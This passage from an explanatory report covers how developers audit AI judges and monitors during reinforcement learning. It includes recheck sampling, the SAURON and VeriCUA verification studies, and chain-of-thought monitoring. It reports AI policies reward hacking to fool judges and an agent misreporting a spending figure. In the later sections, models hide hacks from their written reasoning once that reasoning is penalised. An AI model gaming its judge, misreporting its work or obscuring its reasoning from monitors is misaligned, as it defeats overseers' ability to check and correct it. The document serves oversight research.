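Developers should also split the results by how hard the outputs are to judge. Suppose the judge accepts 10 percent of wrong outputs that are easy to judge and 40 percent of those that are hard. If the hard ones go from a third of all wrong outputs to two thirds, the overall false positive rate rises from 20 to 30 percent because the policy is producing more work that is hard to judge, even though the judge is no worse at either kind. If the rates rise within each group instead, the policy's mistakes have become more convincing. Using the same prompts in every period ensures that the change comes from the policy and not from harder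 questions.

Auditing hard-to-judge and easy-to-judge outputs separately takes more rechecks. Suppose a third of outputs are hard to judge and 60 percent of those are wrong, compared with 15 percent of the easy ones. Finding 200 wrong outputs takes about 330 rechecks in the hard group and 1,330 in the easy group. A developer with a limited budget could start with the hard group, which needs fewer rechecks and is more relevant to the worry about opaque work, though each hard output may take longer to recheck.

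### When recheckers make the same mistake

These sample sizes assume that recheckers are always right. Suppose that early in training the judge accepts 10 of 100 wrong outputs, and the recheckers catch all 10. Later the judge accepts 20, but 10 of those fool the recheckers as well. The recheckers now count only 90 wrong outputs, 10 of which the judge accepted, so they report a false positive rate of 11 percent instead of 20. They also record the other 10 outputs as correct, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. A larger sample would not correct these errors, but it would make the recheckers more confident in the wrong figures.

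When one AI judge rechecks another, there is a particular risk that both will make the same mistake. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that an answer's length can sway AI judges and that these judges can favour their own outputs.

Developers can test recheckers by planting faults in some outputs and including clean versions for comparison. If the recheckers miss 15 of 100 planted faults, they probably miss real faults of the same kind about as often. But a policy may have learned to make mistakes that are harder to spot than any the developers thought of planting.

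### Inspecting the result

A second check is less likely to repeat a judge's mistakes if it uses different evidence. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, built 1,000 tasks in which AI agents operate desktop programs such as browsers and spreadsheets. They compared two ways of judging the agents on 120 completed tasks that people had also judged. An AI judge read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and looked at screenshots of the steps that seemed most relevant. Coded checks read the saved files and the program's state directly. The coded checks agreed with the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the AI judge agreed with it on 95.

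The AI judge tended to miss mistakes that were tiny on screen, such as an agent typing two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The difference between the methods was smaller on individual requirements, where the coded checks agreed with people 97.3 percent of the time and the AI judge 92.2 percent. But a task had about seven requirements on average, and misjudging any one of them could change the verdict on the whole task.

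The coded checks needed substantial repair first. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checks' verdicts with an AI evaluator's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and 76 of these disagreements involved errors in the checks. An automated procedure fixed 68 of the 76, which raised the checks' agreement with people from 85.2 to 94.1 percent. Before the repairs, their agreement with people was only about six points higher than the AI evaluator's. Because the procedure starts from disagreements, it can't find errors that the checks and the AI evaluator both make.

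The comparison also favours code because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that code could not fully check. For instance, it can be difficult to tell from a saved file whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes. Much of the work that is hardest to judge, such as a long argument, has no file or setting that would show whether it is right.

### Checking what an agent reports

Inspecting the final result doesn't always show whether the agent did the work properly. Sanayei and colleagues give the example of an assistant asked to track a user's February spending and update a savings report. It replies only that the report is done. The report lists $1,147 of spending at Amazon, but the account data the assistant retrieved shows $1,832.48. Someone who read only the reply and the report would see a plausible figure and no sign of the error.

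Their system, SAURON, compares the final files with a log of everything the agent did:

1. An investigator model searches the log and the files for evidence about a requirement. It proposes specific claims and gives the location of the source for each.
2. A separate verifier looks up each source. It compares exact values mechanically and passes claims that need interpretation to a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage.
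3. The system accepts the investigator's verdict only if verified claims support it.

If the investigator uses up its budget without reaching a verdict, the requirement counts as unmet. An agent therefore can't gain by making its work too complicated to investigate, but correct work that is equally complicated is also counted as failing.

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 637 pairs of runs, with a fault planted in one version of each pair and none in the other. Some faults, such as fabricated claims, imitated reward hacking. They compared SAURON with Autorubric, an AI judge that normally reads only the agent's reply.

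| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Autorubric, reply only | 51% | 68% |
| Autorubric, with the full log | 84% | 13% |
| SAURON | 97% | 2% |

The full log helped Autorubric a great deal overall, but not when the agent's claims contradicted the final state of the files. In those cases, Autorubric flagged the clean version far more often than the faulty one, whereas SAURON nearly always distinguished the two.

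On 2,586 requirements that people had labelled, SAURON scored an F1 of 0.96 at finding the unmet ones. F1 combines the share of unmet requirements that a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Autorubric, which used only the reply, scored 0.65, and the strongest rival, which could inspect files but not the log, scored 0.92. In a separate test, removing SAURON's access to the log lowered its score by 0.15, while turning off claim verification lowered it by only 0.03, so most of the benefit seems to come from having the right evidence.

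SAURON's judgments differed from people's on 65 of the 2,586 requirements. All but three of these differences were about how to interpret the requirement, and SAURON's interpretation was usually stricter. It cost about $3 per task with the strongest model tested, so rechecking 660 similar tasks would cost around $2,000, which is cheap enough for regular audits. But Sanayei and colleagues have not yet used SAURON as a training reward, so nobody knows how accurate it would be when judging a policy that was learning to fool it.

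### A judge's errors while the policy changes

In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used their judge as a reward and measured its errors during training. The judge reads the record of an agent's work and identifies what evidence is still missing. A second model, the probe, then looks for that evidence in the program the agent was using. On desktop tasks, the judge's verdicts matched the true outcome 74 percent of the time without the probe and 82 percent with it.

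The results depended heavily on what the judge had the probe look for. In one task, every slide of a presentation needed notes, so a single slide without notes proved that the agent had failed. The trained judge had the probe search for such a slide. GPT-5.4 had the same probe compare every slide and never reached a verdict. Across three sets of tasks, the verdicts of a trained judge with only one billion parameters matched the true outcomes more often than those of GPT-5.4 without this training.

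Wang and colleagues then trained one policy with the trained judge and another with an untrained version of the same judge. They compared the judges' verdicts with the true outcomes, which they determined using coded checks. During policy training, the trained judge was right 81.4 percent of the time and the untrained one 77.8 percent. The trained judge had a false negative rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 10.0 percent for the untrained one.

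A low false negative rate doesn't show that a judge is hard to exploit, and false positives seem to have been the larger problem here. The trained judge was wrong on 18.6 percent of attempts. Its false negative rate was 4.6 percent, so false negatives account for at most 4.6 points of this. If each verdict either accepts or rejects the attempt, at least 14 percent of all its verdicts were therefore false positives. For the untrained judge, the minimum is about 12 percent. Developers also need to check whether false positives became more common during training, which would be a sign of exploitation, and an average over the whole run can't show this.

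The trained judge produced a slightly better policy. Given four attempts at each of 280 tasks, that policy solved 132, compared with 128 for the untrained judge's policy and 123 before training.

### Cheaper warning signs

Developers can measure the length and readability of every output without knowing which outputs are correct. These measurements would have given a warning in several of the earlier experiments, such as when Wen and colleagues' programs became more tangled or when answers grew much longer in Liu and colleagues' medical training. A change in the judge's behaviour can also be a warning, as when the DeepMind judge wrote shorter and shorter evaluations of Alice's solutions.

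None of these measures shows that a judge is making more mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues' model became almost unintelligible while its answers stayed correct, and harder problems can need longer answers. A readability measure would also miss the policy that learned to answer with a single bracket, because that answer is short and easy to read.

Changes in length or complexity are more useful for deciding what to recheck. If 10 percent of outputs have become unusually complex, a random sample of 660 would include about 66 of them. A developer could instead recheck 330 complex outputs and 330 others, which would give a much better estimate of the error rate among complex outputs. To estimate the error rate for all outputs, the developer would have to give each complex output less weight, because the sample contains five times their normal share.

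If developers start penalising length or complexity, the measure becomes less useful as a warning, because training will reduce whatever it counts and may make the policy's outputs hard to follow in another way.

### Auditing the judge and the policy before training

Developers can detect some weaknesses before training begins. The risk depends on the policy as well as the judge, so an audit has to examine both. Developers can sample the untrained policy's answers to see which flaws occur, then test the judge on many examples of each flaw. Planting flaws in answers helps because there may be too few natural examples to estimate the judge's error rate reliably. The calibration runs in *OpenComputer* similarly exposed faulty checks before anyone used them to score agents.

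A small sample of the policy's answers can miss important patterns. If a pattern appears in 1 percent of answers, a sample of 300 has about a 5 percent chance of missing it entirely. The same pattern would appear two or three times on average in a training batch of 256 answers.

A judge that passes an audit before training may still miss a stronger policy's mistakes, which may be much harder to catch. Developers therefore need to repeat the audit as the policy improves, using its latest outputs.

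### How training against a monitor can spoil it

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Another model can read this reasoning for signs of reward hacking. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, found that this can work far better than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini effectively despite being the weaker model. By contrast, the probes that Wen and colleagues applied to a model's internal activity did little better than guessing.

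It may seem natural to penalise a model whenever the monitor finds something, but this rewards the model for hiding the evidence as well as for behaving better. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, this was a small run and not part of any production model. Three things changed during training:

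- Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning.
- Features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 percent more common.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The model mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and about 80 of the 126, so the number it left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a slight improvement while the model was hacking more, and one who searched for hacking terms would have seen a large improvement.

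In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa use the case to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the model's reasoning to the training signal in about 8 percent of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company. The post argues that this makes it much harder to trust the model's reasoning to reveal an intention to misbehave.

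Written reasoning can also become misleading even when training doesn't penalise it for mentioning hacks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes training with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. The model learned to hack while claiming in its reasoning that it was really solving the problem, possibly because honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written. *Monitoring Monitorability* warns that length penalties could have a similar effect, because they encourage models to compress their reasoning.

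When a monitor finds a hack, developers can fix the judge or task that let the hack succeed, and keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward. They can also keep recheckers' verdicts out of the reward, because otherwise the policy could start learning to exploit the recheckers' mistakes too.

Audit results become less reliable even when developers use them only to choose between saved versions of a model. Suppose 20 versions all have a true false positive rate of 20 percent, and a developer estimates each rate from a separate sample of 200 wrong outputs. The version with the lowest estimate will appear to have a rate of about 15 percent on average, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Rechecking a new sample from the chosen version would correct this underestimate, but not any mistakes that the recheckers consistently make.
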